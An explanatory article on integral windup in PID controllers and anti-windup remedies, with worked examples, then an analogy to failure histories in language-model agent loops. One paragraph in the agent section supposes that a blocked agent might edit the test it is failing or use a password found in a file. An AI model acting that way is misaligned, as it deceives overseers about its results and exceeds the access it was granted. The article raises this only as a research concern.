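# Integral windup and anti-windup as a model for accumulated failure in AI agent loops

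## What is integral windup, and why do controllers remember past errors?

Integral windup is a fault in automatic controllers that add up their past errors. It occurs when a controller has driven a piece of equipment to its physical limit and the sum keeps growing. When conditions change, the oversized sum holds the equipment at its limit well after the need has gone. Engineers encountered this problem in the air-powered controllers of the last century and have standard remedies for it. Language-model agents, programs in which an AI model acts repeatedly towards a goal, also carry a record of failures from one attempt to the next, so they might go wrong in the same way.

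A feedback controller compares a measurement with a target value, called the setpoint. In a heated room, a sensor measures the temperature, and the controller subtracts the reading from the setpoint to get the error. The controller uses the error to compute a command, which an actuator (a valve, heater or motor) carries out. The room warms or cools, the sensor takes a new reading, and the cycle repeats.

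Most industrial controllers compute the command with some version of one formula, called PID control after its proportional, integral and derivative parts. The proportional part depends on the present error, the integral part on the sum of past errors, and the derivative part on how fast the error is changing. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) cites a survey in which 97% of more than eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals and paper-making used PID. Many controllers leave out the derivative part. On more than 100 boiler-turbine units in Guangdong, China, 94.4% of the controllers had only the proportional and integral parts.

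### Why a proportional controller stops short

The simplest rule makes the command proportional to the error: command = K × error, where the gain K is a fixed number. But most processes need steady effort to stay where they are. A room at 21 °C on a cold day keeps losing heat, so the radiator has to keep working even when the temperature is right. Under the proportional rule, zero error means zero command and no heat. The room therefore settles below 21 °C, where the error is just large enough to produce the heat that the room loses.

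Suppose a process's output equals the command, the setpoint is 5, and the gain is 1. The output can settle only where it equals 1 × (5 − output), which is at 2.5, half the setpoint. A gain of 4 brings it to 4, and a gain of 9 to 4.5. In general, the remaining error is the setpoint divided by (1 + K), where K is the gain, so the error shrinks as the gain rises but never reaches zero.

A very high gain would make the gap negligible, but it can also make the loop unstable. Åström and Murray simulated a process that responds gradually to its command and asked for a change of one unit. At gains of 1, 2 and 5, the process settled 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17 short, and it swung more widely before settling as the gain rose. At a gain of 8, the loop became unstable.

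Another way to close the gap is to add a fixed amount, the bias, to the command, but this works for only one set of conditions. In *The power of external-reset feedback*, Shinskey (2006) describes a tank whose inflow valve is half open when the level is on target. If the outflow matches the flow through the half-open valve, the level stays on target. At any other outflow, the valve needs a different position, and only a lasting error in the level can hold it there. Plant operators used to correct this error by adjusting the bias by hand, which they called manual reset, and the correction lasted until the load on the process changed again.

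In 1929 "Doc" Mason of the Foxboro Company replaced the spring that set the bias with a bellows connected to the controller's output. A restrictor in the air line made the bias follow the output slowly, so the controller now made the adjustments that the operator used to make. Engineers called this automatic reset. According to Shinskey, the equations came much later, and "integral" was not the common name until 1970. Windup is still called "reset windup" in some texts.

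### What the running sum adds

Integral action is the part of the command that is proportional to the running sum of past errors. If the room is half a degree too cold, the sum rises every minute, the command rises with it, and the radiator gets hotter until the room reaches its target temperature. Once the error is zero, the sum stays at the value needed to keep the room at that temperature that day.

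Controllers remember past errors because the present error alone can't determine how much output is needed. A room at exactly 21 °C has zero error on both a mild day and a freezing one, but the radiator has to deliver much more heat on the freezing day. The accumulated sum of past errors reflects this difference because it has risen or fallen until the heat was right.

The textbook chapter *PID Control* gives a short proof that the gap must close completely. Suppose the loop has settled, with a constant command and a constant nonzero error e. After a time t, the integral part of the command contains a term proportional to e × t, which keeps growing. The command is then not constant, which contradicts the assumption. So if the loop settles, the error is zero. Åström and Murray report that engineers sometimes call this "the magic of integral action", and they point out that it holds even if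 the process is not linear and nobody knows in advance how much effort it will take.

The proof requires that the loop can settle. It also implies that if something keeps the error from going to zero, the command cannot level off, and the integral part grows for as long as the obstruction lasts.

### Saturation and windup

Every actuator has a limit. A valve cannot open further than fully open, and a motor has a top speed. An actuator at its limit is saturated, and a stronger command has no effect on it. While the actuator is saturated, the sensor still takes readings and the controller still computes commands, but neither changes what the actuator does.

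An example on the process-control website Controlguru shows windup in a heat exchanger where closing a valve raises the temperature. When the setpoint rises from 200 to 215 °C, the controller closes the valve completely, but the temperature still falls short. Because the error persists, the sum keeps growing, and the computed command moves to impossible valve positions of −5% and then −8%. When the setpoint returns to 200 °C, the error changes sign and the sum starts to shrink at once, but the valve stays closed because the command is still below zero. It begins to open only when enough errors of the opposite sign have cancelled the old ones.

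Windup of this kind is hard to spot on a plant's charts. In the heat-exchanger example, the software cuts the command off at 0% before sending it to the valve, and the chart shows the cut-off value. An operator sees the valve stay shut after the setpoint changes, but can't see the sum of past errors that keeps it shut. Cutting off the command doesn't stop that sum from growing.

### A worked example

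The delay is easy to calculate for a controller with no proportional part, whose command is just the running sum, I. At each step, I changes by 0.5 times the error. The output equals the command when the command is between 0 and 10, and otherwise stays at the nearer limit.

At the start, I = 10 and the setpoint is 12. The output is at its maximum of 10, so the error is 2 and I rises by 1 at every step. After 20 steps, I has reached 30 and the output is still 10. The setpoint then falls to 5, which the output can reach. The error becomes 5 − 10 = −5, and I falls by 2.5 at every step.

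| Step | Setpoint | Running sum I | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 10 | 10 | +2 |
| 10 | 12 | 20 | 10 | +2 |
| 20 | 5 | 30 | 10 | −5 |
| 24 | 5 | 20 | 10 | −5 |
| 28 | 5 | 10 | 10 | −5 |
| 29 | 5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | −2.5 |
| 30 | 5 | 6.25 | 6.25 | −1.25 |

If the integral I had stayed at 10 during the first 20 steps, the output would have dropped to 7.5 at step 21. Instead it drops at step 29, and for the eight steps in between it is twice what it should be, although nothing prevents a lower output.

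The general rule follows from setting the build-up equal to the run-down. During the blocked period the sum rises by 0.5 × (time blocked) × (old error), which is 0.5 × 20 × 2 = 20. Afterwards it falls by 0.5 × (size of the opposite error) at each step, which is 2.5. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives

extra time = time blocked × old error ÷ size of the opposite error = 20 × 2 ÷ 5 = 8.

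The factor 0.5 cancels because a controller that integrates half as fast builds up half the excess but also removes it half as fast. Gentler tuning therefore does not shorten the delay in this example.

The delay also has no upper limit. Two hundred blocked steps instead of 20 would cause 80 extra steps. The delay is longer when the setpoint drops less, because a smaller error reduces the sum more slowly. A drop to 0 would clear the excess in four steps, while a drop to 9, which leaves an error of only 1, would take 40.

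The rule is exact only when both errors are constant, the sum starts at the limit, and the controller has no proportional part. A proportional part would lower the output sooner because the reversed error would reduce the command directly as well as through the sum.

### Overshoot in slow processes

In the worked example, the output approaches its target late but never overshoots, because the process responds immediately. After step 28, the output closes half the remaining distance to 5 at every step. Most real processes lag behind their actuators, so windup carries them past the setpoint.

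When a heater at full power warms a cold room toward a setpoint it can eventually reach, the error is positive until the temperature gets there, so the sum of past errors keeps growing. The sum is largest when the temperature reaches the setpoint, which is when the heat should come down. Instead, the heater stays at full power and the room gets too warm. The sum shrinks only while the room is too warm, because only then is the error negative.

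In a simulation in *PID Control*, the integral part peaks just as the error passes through zero, the actuator stays saturated, and the process overshoots by a wide margin. The command then swings from one limit to the other several times before the loop settles. Åström and Murray simulated a milder case, in which a car under cruise control meets a 6° hill five seconds into the run. The throttle saturates and the car slows. Full throttle gives only slightly more force than the hill exerts against the car, so the car doesn't return to its set speed until second 25. By then the integral is so large that the throttle stays fully open and the car goes too fast, settling only at about second 40.

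In buildings, windup usually occurs when the heating plant shuts down overnight but its controller stays on. No valve position can then warm the rooms, so the error sum grows until morning, as it would under saturation. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, describe windup as the most frequently documented problem with integral action in this field. Their review includes a simulation of such a night, with the plant off from 22:00 to 06:00 and the setpoint at 21 °C. After the restart, the accumulated sum held the valve fully open. The room overshot its setpoint by more than 6 °C and had not recovered when the simulation ended.

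The controller's settings help explain the result. With a gain of 0.75 per degree and an integral time of 24 minutes, each degree of average shortfall over the eight hours (480 minutes) adds 0.75 × 480 ÷ 24 = 15 to the integral term, which is 15 times the change needed to move the valve from fully closed to fully open. By the unwinding rule, a night averaging 6 degrees too cold would take about eight hours at 6 degrees too warm to unwind.

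The same thing happened in real chemical plants in the early days of automatic reset. Shinskey describes reactors that operators filled cold, with the temperature controller already on and a separate valve shutting off the steam. By the time someone opened the steam supply, the bellows that held the integral term was at full pressure. The control valve stayed wide open until the temperature had crossed its setpoint, so the batch overheated. Shinskey notes that the overshoot would be worse in a reaction that gives off heat, and the plant could lose its product.

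### Agent loops, harnesses and context

A language model takes in text and produces text. On its own it cannot run a program, open a file or find out whether a suggestion worked. An AI agent combines the model with software that does these things, called the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the parts fit together in Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's computer.

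The harness first builds a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model then either produces a final message for the user or requests a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model, which responds again. This cycle is the agent loop. It ends when the model produces a message for the user and no further tool call. Bolin notes that one user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

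A model's context is the text it receives at each step, which usually includes its earlier actions and their results. Codex resends the conversation history, including messages and tool calls from earlier turns, with every request instead of relying on a copy on OpenAI's servers, so the model's information about what it has already done comes from that text.

Failures enter the context in the same way as successes. The harness appends a program's error messages and its exit code, the number that marks success or failure (Vaughan, 2026, *The Codex CLI Agent Loop Explained*). If an agent tries to install software five times and lacks the necessary permission each time, the sixth prompt contains five commands and five error messages. The agent's failure history consists of the failed actions and error messages that remain in the context.

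An error message kept in the record often names the missing file or the faulty line, and a model that never received it could easily issue the same command again. Keeping the record unchanged also saves computing, because the provider can reuse its earlier work on a prompt only if the new prompt begins with exactly the same text. If an early entry changes, everything after it must be processed again. For this reason, Codex's developers prefer to add a new message at the end when some setting changes, rather than edit the old ones.

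The history cannot grow forever because every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle in one call. Once a conversation passes a set length, Codex compacts it by replacing the list of messages with a shorter one that represents what has happened so far. Until then, the failed attempts stay in the context.

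## How do clamping, conditional integration and back-calculation prevent windup?

Anti-windup is any method that keeps a controller's running sum from growing uselessly while the actuator is saturated. Without it, the sum in the worked example reached 30 and the output came down eight steps late. Of the standard methods, clamping limits the size of the sum, conditional integration stops adding to it at certain times, and back-calculation subtracts from it the part of the command that the actuator could not carry out.

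A simpler precaution is to limit the setpoint to what the actuator can deliver. If the setpoint in the example were capped at 10, the error would be zero and the sum would stay at 10. But cautious caps leave part of the actuator's range unused, as *PID Control* points out, and they don't prevent windup caused by disturbances. A heater that can reach every permitted setpoint on a normal winter day may still fall short on an exceptionally cold one, and then the sum winds up.

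### Clamping

Clamping sets a fixed upper and lower bound on the running sum. At each step the controller computes

new I = I + 0.5 × error, cut off at 0 and 10.

During the 20 blocked steps, the error of 2 would add 1 to I each time, but the bound holds I at 10, so the length of the blocked period doesn't affect the recovery. When the setpoint falls to 5, the error becomes −5, I drops by 2.5, and the output is 7.5 one step later and 6.25 the step after that.

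Only the bounds need tuning, and the actuator's own limits are the natural choice. Hall, Hodel and Hung, in *Variable Structure PID Control to Prevent Integrator Windup*, divide these limits by the integral gain, because their controller sums the raw errors and multiplies by the gain afterwards. They add that the right choice is not always clear. A bound of 15 in the example would let I rise to 15, and the output would fall at step 23 instead of step 21. A bound of 8 would be worse because the output could never exceed 8, so the loop would settle 1 short of a setpoint of 9, which the actuator can reach.

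Clamping still allows some overshoot in a slow process. As a cold room warms up, the sum begins to fall only after the temperature has passed the setpoint, but it has a much shorter distance to fall. In the simulated night that Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe, the controller's settings mean that the integral term falls by about 0.03 of the valve's travel for each minute the room is one degree too warm. At that temperature, a clamped sum would take 16 minutes to fall from fully open to half open, compared with the estimated eight hours at six degrees too warm for the unclamped sum.

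The word "clamping" also appears in names for the other two methods. *PID Control* gives "integrator clamping" as another name for conditional integration, and *Anti-Windup in PID Control* (Caparroz, Soltesz and colleagues, 2026) uses "control signal clamping" for the fastest form of back-calculation.

### Conditional integration

Conditional integration adds an error to the sum only when some condition holds, and otherwise leaves the sum as it is. An obvious condition is that the actuator must not be saturated:

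if the command is at or above 10, keep I; otherwise, new I = I + 0.5 × error.

This rule fails in the example. The sum starts at 10, so it freezes immediately and does not grow during the blocked period. But when the setpoint falls to 5, the command is still 10, so the rule also prevents the reduction in the sum that would lower the command. The output stays at 10 permanently, with an error of −5.

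A strong enough proportional part can break the lock, because a reversed error lowers the command even while the sum is frozen. Suppose the sum froze at 12 and the error is now −5. A proportional gain of 1 brings the command down to 7, and integration resumes. A gain of 0.2 brings it only to 11, which is still above the limit, so integration stays off. Switching integration off whenever the error is large carries the same risk, because if the loop comes to rest at an error above the threshold, the controller cannot remove it. LTH's *Handin 4*, an exercise from a control course in Lund, asks students to construct such a case.

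The sign of the error solves the problem. The better rule freezes the sum only if the command is at its limit and the error would push it further in:

if the command is at or above 10 and the error is positive, keep I; otherwise, new I = I + 0.5 × error.

The lower limit needs the same rule with the sign of the error reversed. In the example, I stays at 10 for 20 steps because the error is positive. When the error turns negative at step 20, integration resumes immediately, and the output is 7.5 at step 21, the same as with clamping.

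This rule has no parameter to tune, but it leaves the sum at whatever value it had when saturation began. Suppose a large setpoint change saturates the heater while the sum is 3, and holding the new temperature requires a steady command of 9. Once the error shrinks enough for the command to leave its limit, the sum still has to climb from 3 to 9, so the last part of the approach is slow.

### Back-calculation

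Back-calculation lets the controller keep adding errors but corrects the sum by the difference between the command the actuator could carry out and the command the controller issued. For the example:

new I = I + 0.5 × error + 0.5 × (limited command − issued command).

The first 0.5 is the integration rate. The second is the fraction of the excess that the controller removes at each step, and it could have a different value. While the actuator is within its limits, the term in brackets is zero and the controller behaves as usual.

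At the first blocked step, the issued command is exactly 10, so the correction is zero and I rises to 11. At the next step, the error adds 1 again but the correction subtracts 0.5, so I becomes 11.5. It then rises to 11.75 and approaches 12, where the correction of −1 cancels the error's contribution of +1. When the setpoint falls, I is 12 and the error is −5, which contributes −2.5. With the correction of −1, the new value of I is 12 − 2.5 − 1 = 8.5. The output falls to 8.5 at step 21 and 6.75 at step 22.

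The value at which the sum comes to rest follows from setting the two additions equal:

resting value = limit + (integration rate × error ÷ correction fraction) = 10 + (0.5 × 2 ÷ 0.5) = 12.

In this formula, the excess depends on the size of the error and not on how long the output is blocked, so 2,000 blocked steps would leave the same excess as 20. With an unreachable setpoint of 50, the error would be 40, the sum would settle at 50, and the output would start to fall at step 24, three steps later than with clamping.

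The table compares the methods on the original example. The actuator is blocked until step 20 in each case.

| Method | Sum at step 20 | First step with output below 10 | Output at that step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 30 | 29 | 7.5 |
| Clamping at 10 | 10 | 21 | 7.5 |
| Freezing whenever the command is at or above 10 | 10 | never | – |
| Freezing only when the error pushes further in | 10 | 21 | 7.5 |
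| Back-calculation, correction fraction 0.1 | 18.8 | 23 | 9.6 |
| Back-calculation, correction fraction 0.5 | 12 | 21 | 8.5 |
| Back-calculation, correction fraction 1 | 11 | 21 | 7.5 |

### The tracking time constant

Engineers usually express the speed of the correction as a tracking time constant, which is roughly how long the controller takes to remove two-thirds of an excess once nothing is adding to it. The correction fraction is the length of one step divided by this constant, so a fraction of 0.5 corresponds to a constant of two steps and a fraction of 0.1 to ten steps. The shortest useful constant in a digital controller is one step, which removes the whole excess at once.

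If the constant is too long, the remedy is weak. At ten steps, the sum in the example still climbs to 18.8 and the output comes down two steps late. Hall and colleagues saw this weakness in simulations of an electric furnace with an input between 0 and 10 volts. Every remedy they tried was better than none, but back-calculation with a correction gain of 1 performed poorly because the error kept pushing the sum up against the correction. Raising the gain to 100 made it nearly indistinguishable from their own method, which adjusts the sum during saturation until the command is right at the limit.

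If the constant is too short, a brief disturbance can wipe out a useful sum. Suppose a slow process is resting at its setpoint with a sum of 8, and its controller has a proportional gain of 2. One faulty reading makes the error appear to be 5 for a single step. The command jumps to 8 + 2 × 5 = 18, which is 8 above the limit, and integration adds 2.5 to the sum. With a constant of one step, the correction subtracts the full 8, leaving a sum of 2.5. When the next reading is correct, the command is 2.5, although the process needs 8. With a constant of ten steps, the correction subtracts only 0.8, leaving a sum of 9.7, which is much closer to 8. *PID Control* gives this warning particularly for controllers with a derivative part, which reacts strongly to sudden jumps.

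A short constant can also make a controller reduce power too early. It keeps the total command very close to the limit. With a limit of 10, a gain of 2 and an error of 4, the proportional part is 8, so the sum settles near 2. When the error shrinks to 3, the proportional part falls to 6. Unless the sum rises by 2 in the same time, the heater drops below full power while the room is still 3 degrees too cold.

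The usual advice is to set the constant equal to the integral time, the setting that determines how fast the controller integrates relative to its proportional action. For controllers with a derivative part, *PID Control* suggests the square root of the product of the integral and derivative times as a rule of thumb. Caparroz and colleagues tested the usual advice in simulations of controllers with proportional and integral parts, on processes that respond after a delay and then approach their new value gradually. They searched for the constant that gave the smallest total error when a temporary disturbance saturated the actuator. The best value was always below the integral time.

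One of their simpler formulas shows what it depends on:

tracking time constant ÷ integral time = 1.5R − 0.63x − 0.3.

Here R is the share of the required change in the command that lies beyond the limit, and x is the response time of the controlled loop divided by that of the process alone, so a small x means an aggressive controller. If a disturbance requires the command to go from 0 to 25 and the limit is 10, R is 0.6. With x = 0.5, the formula gives 0.285 of the integral time. If the disturbance requires a command of only 12.5, R is 0.2 and the result is negative, which means the controller should remove the whole excess at every step.

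No remedy was best in every simulation. For aggressive controllers, back-calculation with the usual constant was best when a setpoint change saturated the actuator temporarily and the process responded slowly but with little delay. In these cases, removing the excess at once gave up to 65% more total error because the controller left saturation too soon. When the delay was as long as the response time, the order reversed, but the differences were at most 7%. For a disturbance in a process with little delay, the more elaborate of the new formulas gave 38% less total error than the usual constant in one case.

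The worked example belongs to a third group, in which the setpoint can't be reached until someone changes it. Back-calculation with the usual constant was generally the best choice for this group. The exceptions were slow processes with little delay and moderate or gentle tuning, where conditional integration gave up to 25% less error. At high saturation, a wrong choice could make the total error 15 times the lowest achievable. The worked example doesn't show these differences because its process responds immediately and its controller has no proportional part.

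### Resetting the sum and switching controllers

Another remedy, called preloading, is to set the sum to a chosen value during saturation. The operator or designer picks the value that gives an acceptable overshoot. Makers of early controllers sold an add-on called a batch unit that did this when a plant started up. According to *PID Control*, some versions can still wind up during disturbances because they are designed for large setpoint changes.

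Resetting the sum to 0 often works badly. Suppose the controller in the example does this whenever the command reaches 10, and the setpoint is 12. The sum rises from 0 to 6, then to 9, then to 10.5, and the controller resets it. The output keeps cycling through 0, 6 and 9, with an average of 5, although the actuator could deliver a steady 10. Resetting the sum every time the error reaches zero causes a similar problem. To hold the output at a setpoint of 5, the sum must stay at 5, but the reset discards that value as soon as the controller reaches it.

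The same mismatch between issued and applied commands arises when a controller is running but something else sets the actuator, such as an operator moving a valve by hand or a second controller. The idle controller keeps summing an error it cannot influence, so its command can drift far from the valve's actual position. If the operator holds the valve at 6 and the idle controller's command has drifted to 9, the valve jumps by 3 when the operator hands over control.

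Bumpless transfer means switching without this jump. The idle controller's sum has to follow the command the actuator is receiving. With the valve at 6, a proportional gain of 1 and an error of 0.5, the sum should be 5.5, so that the two parts add up to 6 at the switch. Back-calculation does this if the controller receives the valve's actual position as its "limited command", and the correction falls to zero once the two commands agree. Yamé and Kinnaert observe that the extra loops become cumbersome in a plant with many controllers, because every idle controller needs its own.

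### From valve motors to a general theory

Some of the earliest controllers could not wind up because a motor drove the valve directly and the motor's position served as the running sum. When the valve reached its stop, the motor stopped too, so the sum stopped growing. Windup became possible when manufacturers moved the integration into the controller. They found ways to prevent windup but often kept them as trade secrets, so engineers rediscovered the problem when they began running controllers on digital computers.

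H. A. Fertik and C. W. Ross published a digital control algorithm with an anti-windup feature in 1967. Hall and colleagues call it the earliest treatment they know of. Lawrence, Stewart and colleagues credit it with back-calculation in *Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2020). In their formulation, the controller keeps two running sums, one of the errors and one of the differences between limited and issued commands. It multiplies the second sum by a constant and adds the result to the command. A constant of zero gives no protection, and a larger constant brings the command back within its limits faster.

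In the 1980s, engineers looked for a principle behind the separate anti-windup methods. Raymond Hanus's conditioning technique, which Kinnaert, Hanus and Henrotte (1987) set out in general form, adjusts the controller for any difference between the command it computes and the input the process receives. The technique applies to controllers with several inputs and outputs, and can be used for bumpless transfer.

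Caparroz and colleagues describe a related scheme from 1986, in which the controller updates its sum using the error that would have produced the command actually applied. With a gain of 1, a sum of 10 and an error of 2, the controller issues 12 but the actuator delivers 10. An error of 0 would have produced 10, so the controller updates its sum as if the error had been 0, leaving it at 10. The scheme does not work for rejecting disturbances and can be sensitive to errors in the model.

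In *Integrator Windup and How to Avoid It*, Åström and Rundqwist (1989) reviewed several ad hoc methods and then gave a general procedure that unified the ideas. Kothare, Campo and colleagues (1993) extended this work in *A Unified Framework for the Study of Anti-Windup Designs*. In their two-step approach, the engineer first designs a controller as if the actuator had no limits, then adds a correction that reduces the harm those limits cause. They showed that all the linear anti-windup schemes known at the time were special cases of one framework. Conditional integration is not one of these schemes because switching the integrator on and off is a nonlinear operation.

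### What the stability guarantees assume

Stopping the sum from growing does not guarantee that the whole loop will settle. In *Multiplier theory for stability analysis of anti-windup control systems*, Kothare and Morari derived conditions under which it will, and showed that a computer can check them by convex optimisation, a type of calculation that reliably finds a solution if one exists. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a loop that fails them may still be stable.

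*A tutorial on modern anti-windup design* (Galeani et al., 2009) explains two families of later methods that build the guarantee into the design. Direct linear anti-windup filters the difference between the issued and limited commands and uses the result to correct the controller. Model recovery anti-windup runs a model of the process alongside the real one and steers the loop back towards the behaviour it would have had without the limit.

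Clamping requires only the actuator's limits, while back-calculation requires the actuator's actual output, either measured by a sensor or estimated by a model. If the model is wrong, back-calculation can fail to prevent windup. Suppose the valve in the example jams at 10 while the model still puts its maximum at 40. The issued and modelled commands then stay equal as they rise, so the correction stays at zero and the sum reaches 30, as it would with no remedy. A sensor on the valve would detect the difference immediately. A model that sets the limit too low leaves part of the actuator's range unused.

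A proof of stability also needs a description of how strongly and how fast the process responds, and whether it settles on its own. According to Turner and Postlethwaite's *Local Anti-Windup Compensation Using Output Limiting*, most schemes with guarantees assume that the process settles on its own.

### When the process is unstable

An unstable process moves away from its target on its own, and it moves faster the further away it is. A saturated actuator may then be too weak to bring it back. Suppose a deviation grows by 10% at every step and the actuator can remove at most 10 units per step. At a deviation of 99, growth adds 9.9 units and the actuator removes 10, so recovery is just possible. At 100, the two cancel. At 101, growth adds 10.1, so the deviation rises to 101.1, then 101.21, and keeps accelerating even though the actuator is pushing in the right direction at full strength.

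Adjusting the running sum cannot help beyond that point, because the controller is already issuing the best command available. In a stable process, by contrast, the deviation eventually stops growing even while the actuator is saturated, so an anti-windup scheme has time to work.

For an unstable process, a designer can guarantee recovery only from a limited range of starting conditions. Turner and Postlethwaite therefore try to keep the actuator from saturating deeply. They choose a measurable output that becomes large when the command does, and add a correction that acts when this output crosses a set limit. In their simulation of an unstable process, the command oscillated heavily without the correction, but with it the actuator saturated only slightly and the response was close to that of a loop with no actuator limit. The method works only for disturbances and starting states within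 certain bounds, and choosing the output limit took some trial and judgement even in this simple case.

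## Which parts of an agent loop correspond to the integrator, the actuator and its limit?

An agent loop has the same basic structure as a thermostat controlling a heater. The finished task is the setpoint, a test result or error message is the sensor reading, and the model's next action is the command. Windup also requires a running sum, an actuator and a limit, which are harder to identify in an agent.

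| Control loop | Agent loop | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A failed check | Partial: most checks give only pass or fail |
| Running sum | The failure history, plus any retry count or urgency that the harness adds | Partial: text has no plus or minus sign |
| Actuator | The set of permitted actions | Partial: the agent can switch to a different action |
| Saturation | No permitted action can succeed | Good, but the harness usually can't detect it |

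### Matching the parts

A temperature error has a size and a sign, because a room can be slightly or very cold, or too warm. A software test usually gives only pass or fail, so the error is 1 or 0. Counting the failed tests gives the error a size, but the lowest possible count is zero, when every test passes. An integrator's sum falls only when the error is negative, so an agent loop lacks the usual way of clearing it.

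The harness stores the failure history, and the model responds to it. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) expresses this in equations where the model draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on the text the harness gives it.

In a PID controller, an engineer chooses how strongly the running sum affects the command. A language model has no such setting, so only experiments can show how strongly, and in which direction, a failure history affects its next action. Some harnesses also count retries, or send an urgent reprompt, a more insistent message sent after the agent fails to finish. A retry count is closer to a true integrator than a conversation is, because ordinary code can add to it, cap it or reset it.

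The actuator is the set of actions that the harness allows. *The helmsman*, an online book, likewise treats permissions and sandboxes (isolated environments where an agent's programs run) as the actuator's limits. If an agent lacks permission to install some software, every attempt to install it that way will fail. But this is saturation only if every other permitted route also fails. If the agent could install the software in its own folder, it has failed to choose an available action that would work.

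A controller can detect saturation by comparing its command with the actuator's known limit. To detect the equivalent, an agent's harness would have to establish that no sequence of permitted actions can complete the task, which is rarely possible outside an experiment designed to make the task impossible. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues report that the preferred remedy for windup in buildings is to disable the controller whenever the heating system is off. A harness could similarly pause an agent while a server is down, but only if something reports the outage.

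### Where the comparison fails

In the worked example of windup, eight errors of −5 cancelled 20 errors of +2, and the controller kept no record of either. If an agent fails 20 times and then succeeds eight times, its context contains all 20 failures and all eight successes. The successes may change how the model responds to the failures, but they don't remove them. Compaction may remove them, but Codex compacts a conversation when it gets too long, whether or not the agent has succeeded.

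An integrator adds the same amount for every error of the same size, but error messages in an agent's context differ in how much information they add. The twentieth copy of "permission denied" adds almost none, while a single message that names a missing file may be all the agent needs to succeed, so a longer failure history can lead to fewer later failures.

The direction of the feedback may also differ. An integrator opposes the error, and even during saturation its growing sum doesn't make a cold room colder. A failure history could make the model more likely to fail again, and each new failure would add to the history and raise the chance of another. Such a loop doesn't need saturation, because it can get worse even when a permitted action would work.

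An excessive command to a valve is harmless while the valve is saturated, but a blocked agent that receives increasingly urgent messages may turn to other tools. It could edit the test it is failing or use a password it finds in a file, if the sandbox doesn't prevent this. Such rule-breaking would result from pressure during the blocked period, whereas windup is an excess that continues after the obstacle has gone.

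That excess is also harder to observe in an agent, because an agent loop usually ends when the task is complete, whereas a thermostat keeps running after the room reaches its setpoint. Windup is visible only if the obstacle disappears while work remains. A release test creates this situation by blocking an agent for a set number of attempts, removing the obstacle and measuring what the agent does next.

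### Earlier accounts of agents as control loops

Engineers and researchers have compared agents with control systems before, usually to make the agents more reliable. In the talk *Loop Engineering from first principles*, Kyle Mistele, a co-founder of HumanLayer, argues that coding agents should work towards a defined state of the codebase. Software tools or other agents act as sensors that detect departures from that state, and the coding agent makes one small, reviewable change at a time. The limit on each change is deliberate and protects the people who review the code.

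Zhang and colleagues treat the harness as the controller and define three measures of its reliability:

- **Stability:** the agent's expected distance from its goal does not increase from one step to the next.
- **Context drift:** the difference between the current contents of the context and its contents at the start, which they express as a statistical divergence.
- **Control lag:** the number of steps between the detection of a problem and the arrival of a correction at the model.

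These definitions don't capture windup. An agent that repeats a hopeless action forever stays at the same distance from its goal, so it counts as stable. Context drift would rise as error messages pile up, but it could also rise as useful results pile up. The paper does give good evidence that the harness matters. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% in one harness and 55.4% in another.

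*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys systems in which a language model supervises a fast conventional controller, occasionally adjusting its targets or settings while the controller keeps the equipment stable. Du and Chan treat the model's response time as a delay and a failed call as a lost message, after which the controller keeps its previous settings. They represent false but plausible output as a disturbance that is unlikely to exceed a given size. That bound does not depend on the model's earlier mistakes, so it leaves out the possibility that one error makes the next more likely. They call the lack of formal stability proofs the field's central open problem.

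Some systems contain an actual running sum. In *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026), one language model scores the quality of another's reasoning between 0 and 1, and a PID controller compares the score with a target of 0.8. The controller's output helps set how confrontational the next round of prompting is. A score of 0 produces an error of 0.8, while a perfect score produces an error of −0.2, so one round scored 0 would take four perfect rounds to cancel. The sum can't grow for long, because the process stops within five rounds. Chang and Geng acknowledge that PID is only an approximation here, since language-model agents don't behave like the linear systems of classical control theory.

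*Dynamic Governance of Multi-LLM Agent Systems for Collaborative Conversational Outcomes* (Liss, Desmond and Gil Gallego, 2026) uses a PID controller in simulated sales conversations. One agent tries to persuade a website visitor, played by another agent, to contact a financial adviser. The error is the gap between the visitor's resistance score and a target. When the conversation stagnates, the sum of errors grows and widens the range in which the next score may fall. The paper's equations cap this range but not the sum. A separate rule changes the sales approach or ends the conversation when resistance has not changed for three turns, which leaves little time for windup.

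The full system led 78.1% of simulated visitors to contact an adviser, compared with 46.1% for a language model with only a written instruction. This is weak evidence that the running sum helped, because the simpler system also lacked the component that selected the sales message. The controller also limits the resistance score the visitor agent can report, and a contact counted as a success only if the final score was low enough.

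In other work the accumulated quantity makes the agent calmer. Sharma (2026), in *Gubernaut*, describes a controller for agents that face hostile users. A small model rates the intensity of each message from 0 to 1 and its tone from −1 to +1. The controller then updates a number called arousal:

new arousal = arousal + gain × provocation − decay, cut off at fixed limits.

Provocation is the intensity multiplied by the hostility of the tone, and it is zero for friendly or neutral messages. When arousal is high, the controller instructs the agent to respond to the evidence without mirroring the hostility, and it makes the reply less random. Sharma doesn't publish the gain or the decay. If a hostile message added 0.3 and every turn subtracted 0.1, four in a row would raise arousal from 0 to 0.8, and eight calm turns would bring it back to 0.

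Sharma tested the system on four models and had the same four models judge the replies. The regulated agent was judged calmer in 15 of the 16 combinations of agent model and judge, and the difference was statistically significant in 13. The comparison agent had no instruction to stay calm, so the experiment doesn't show that a running sum works better than a fixed instruction. The fall in arousal after the hostility ends also follows directly from the formula.

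In *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, Duan, Shieh and colleagues studied agents that repeat the same action without progress. They argue for treating this as an online control problem, which means detecting and correcting the repetition while the agent is running. They measured the entropy of the agents' actions, which is low when the next action is highly predictable. Entropy fell gradually, starting tens to hundreds of turns before the repetition began.

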